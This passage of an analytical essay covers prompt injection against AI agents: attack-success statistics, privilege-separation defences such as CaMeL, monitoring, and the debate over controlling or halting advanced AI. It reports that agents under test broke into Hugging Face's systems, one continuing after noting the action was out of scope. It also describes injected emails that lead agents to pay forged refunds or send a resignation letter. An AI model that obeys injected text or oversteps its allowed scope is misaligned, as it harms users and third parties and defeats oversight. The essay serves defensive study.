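Both statements are judgements made without citing a theorem. David C's explanation concerns current language models, and a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. His judgement is still well supported, because he points to a record of failed defences and explains why they fail. It also fits NIST's observation that the widely used learning algorithms lack information-theoretic security proofs, so anyone who deploys one has some risk to manage.

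A related theorem applies when an agent cannot check a claim it receives. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) considers an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement may be true or forged. If the agent has no way to check, it observes the same thing in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability p. It pays a forger with probability p and refuses an honest traveller with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other.

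This is an indistinguishability result, so new information can remove the problem. If the agent can look up approvals in the department's own records, it can tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that an indistinguishable pair always exists, since that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work more independently, but this is again a judgement. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also gives a conditional result, showing that under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content can face computational barriers that better programming cannot remove.

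A designer can act on the judgement without waiting for a theorem, because if she wrongly expects some injections to succeed, she has only built safeguards she didn't need. If she instead relies on a filter to stop them all and one gets through, an attacker controls whatever her agent controls.

### Why a low failure rate reassures so little

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

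1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Measured values of p are in the region of 1%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that participants in a public contest made 272,000 injection attacks on 13 leading models. Every model complied with some of the attacks, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The table shows what such rates mean for an attacker who can keep trying.

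| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99.99% | practically 100% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a message that the model reliably ignores will keep failing, while someone who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. An attacker can also try many victims once instead of one victim repeatedly. If he sends one message to a million people whose assistants each obey it with probability 0.5%, about 5,000 assistants will obey it.

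This is why Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks useless. He writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

### Limiting what a failure can do

If the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, the designer can still limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. David C recommends a simple version that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a person's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant that reads email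 from strangers should have only the access one would give a stranger.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces privilege separation to work on operating systems, where engineers split a program into a small privileged part and an unprivileged part that deals with outsiders. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged part can do only limited damage. Detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt to them, whereas privilege separation doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

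Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply the rule. Three of them show how the remaining risk shrinks as the agent loses freedom.

| Design | Example | What hidden text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | "Send today's schedule to my boss" | Change the content of the email, but not add other actions |
| A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no | Collecting this month's invoices for the accounts department | Get its own file wrongly counted as an invoice |
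| The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A customer-service chatbot that links to an order or a settings page | Nothing, if it is in the results |

None of these agents can do everything a general-purpose agent can. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current class of language models, so they ask which useful agents designers can build in the meantime.

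### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps more of that freedom. It extends a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
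2. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address. The privileged model never sees the email or the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a security policy. Here the policy might allow the reminder only if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise ask the user.

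Willison's original design lacked the last two steps, so hidden text in the email could have made the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would have used it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent. The agent takes only actions that belong to a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information, and every action must satisfy the security policies. Untrusted text may influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee doesn't cover the truth of what the quarantined model returns, so a summary of a dishonest email may still be misleading. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a group of agents can lack the guarantee even if each member has it, although an extension that tracks untrusted data between agents restored it.

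CaMeL's developers argued for the guarantee from the system's design but did not prove it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note the missing soundness theorem and gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its central security theorems. On a set of banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Someone still has to write a policy that forbids the right things, as with other verified software.

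CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office and banking tasks while some of the data contain injections. In *SecureClaw* (2026), another group reports running the released software, adapted to the group's test setup. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack (30%) and 195 of 629 with one (31%). The group's own system completed 59 and 356. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but Garby and colleagues also found that turning on the policy checks halved the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

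Zero successes in 629 attacks is weak evidence of security by itself, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. The privileged model never reads the attacker's text, which is a better reason for confidence. Test scores also depend heavily on the tasks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a model trained to resist injections completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but 53.4% on a new test with more changeable tasks, and the attackers' success rate rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

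Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are hard for any system that plans before it reads. If the refund email is genuine, the user may want the approval to change what the agent does, and an agent that ignores everything in the email will fail to pay an honest traveller. Some of this loss may be temporary. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL reduced task completion by less with stronger models, probably because those models write better plans.

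### Watching, narrowing and withholding

Even a well-designed agent needs monitoring. David C advises organisations to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed actions may reveal one early.

Monitoring could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and staff notice one failed attempt in twenty and then block the attacker for good. The probability that he fails and gets caught on a given attempt is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. His chance of succeeding before he is caught is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%, even if he keeps trying indefinitely. Without monitoring, he would almost certainly succeed eventually. The benefit disappears if he can return under another name, or if he practises on his own copy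 of the system, where nobody sees his failures.

OpenAI also looks for failures before attackers find them. It trained a language model to attack its own browser agent in simulation and to learn from each result. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and released the improved version to all users. The method probably makes attacks harder, since OpenAI can see its agent's private reasoning and outsiders can't. But finding some attacks doesn't show how many remain, so OpenAI can't use the method to calculate the remaining risk.

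Limiting how a system is used is often easier than either. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them, and to give it a specific task instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed". An agent that isn't logged in to a bank can't transfer money from it, whatever it reads.

Sometimes no narrower use is worth having. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A recruiter might accept the risk for a tool that only suggests what order to read CVs in, but the same model shouldn't be able to change the payroll because of something it read in a CV.

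### Who bears the risk, and who may accept it

Many designers ask users to confirm important actions, which is sensible when the choice is rare and clear, such as a large payment. But the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users tire of such requests, and Willison adds that people who see too many may approve everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. Once users stop reading the requests, confirmation mainly protects the company, which can say that the user approved the action.

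In the resignation example, OpenAI chose the safeguards and earned the revenue, but the user would have had to explain the letter. She can reasonably accept that risk for herself if she knows about it and can do without the agent, but she can't accept it for other people. An assistant that reads her inbox also reads messages from her colleagues and doctor, who haven't agreed to the risk. The designer can't ask them, so the designer has to protect them by restricting the agent.

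The history of SQL injection shows what happens when designers put off precautions. David C recalls that the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few guarded against them. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaked data, and he fears a similar wave from prompt injection. Much of the harm from leaked data falls on the people it describes, who had no part in designing the websites.

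In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that whoever deploys an agent or gives it resources should remain identifiable and accountable for what it does. That would give the people who can reduce the risk a reason to do so, but it works only for harm that somebody can compensate.

### The argument for not building advanced AI

For the most capable systems, some researchers consider withholding the only acceptable choice. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI can't be controlled and so shouldn't be built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Their case needs roughly these premises:

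- Nobody can guarantee control over an AI system that is more capable than people.
- Losing control could cause harm that nobody can reverse, including human extinction.
- Such systems would run so often, and in so many copies, that even a rare failure would eventually happen.
- The benefits don't justify taking this risk.

The argument is persuasive because the harm could be irreversible. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which no return is possible. Monitoring, compensation and learning from accidents are useless after such an outcome, because they work only if people can still respond. Prompt injection is different, because a company whose agent leaks a file can shut the agent down and repair it.

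Großmann supports the claim about rare failures by pointing to frequent use, systems that copy themselves, and competition that favours less careful systems. If each use had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion independent uses would be about 63%, by the same arithmetic as for the attacker with 100 attempts. He also mentions a real loss of control in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one agent noted that this was outside the intended scope and continued because its peers were doing it. People contained those agents, so the incident is evidence that control can fail, but not that the failure would be permanent.

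The impossibility theorems support the argument less than they seem to. The proof of uncontrollability in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey relies on degenerate cases, such as an order to disobey. No system can satisfy that order, but an operator loses nothing by never giving it. The undecidability result for verification applies to a checker that must handle arbitrary programs, and designers don't have to build an arbitrary program. The survey also lists four meanings of "control" that Yampolskiy distinguishes, from a system that takes orders literally to one that decides for itself what is best for people in the long term. A proof that literal obedience fails doesn't settle whether some intermediate kind of control would be safe enough.

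Fields with impossibility theorems still produce useful systems. Encryption works although Shannon's theorem rules out perfect secrecy with short keys, and Linux checks programs every day despite Rice's theorem. The lack of a perfect guarantee doesn't show whether a risk is high or low. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, but engineers know that bridges rarely do because they have built many and learned from those that fell. Nobody can collect that kind of record for a failure that leaves no chance to try again.

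Großmann draws a different conclusion from Yampolskiy's, despite what the title of his paper might suggest. He argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people's values differ and change. He also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, and that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. If he is right, a halt until somebody solves alignment would never end, and a solution wouldn't make AI safe anyway. He warns that waiting for one could delay measures already needed, such as monitoring AI's effects on society and preparing institutions to respond quickly. Someone who fears an irreversible failure can answer that these measures would come too late to prevent one, and that a permanent halt is acceptable.

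So the disagreement depends on how likely an irreversible failure is, which no theorem can tell us, and on who has to prove their case. Missing evidence is a reason to wait if the builders must show that the risk is low, but it allows them to continue if the critics must show that it is high. A company can't settle this by accepting the risk itself, as it might for a browser agent, because people can decline to use a browser but can't opt out of an accident that affects everyone. The decision would have to rest with governments or another body that can act for the public.
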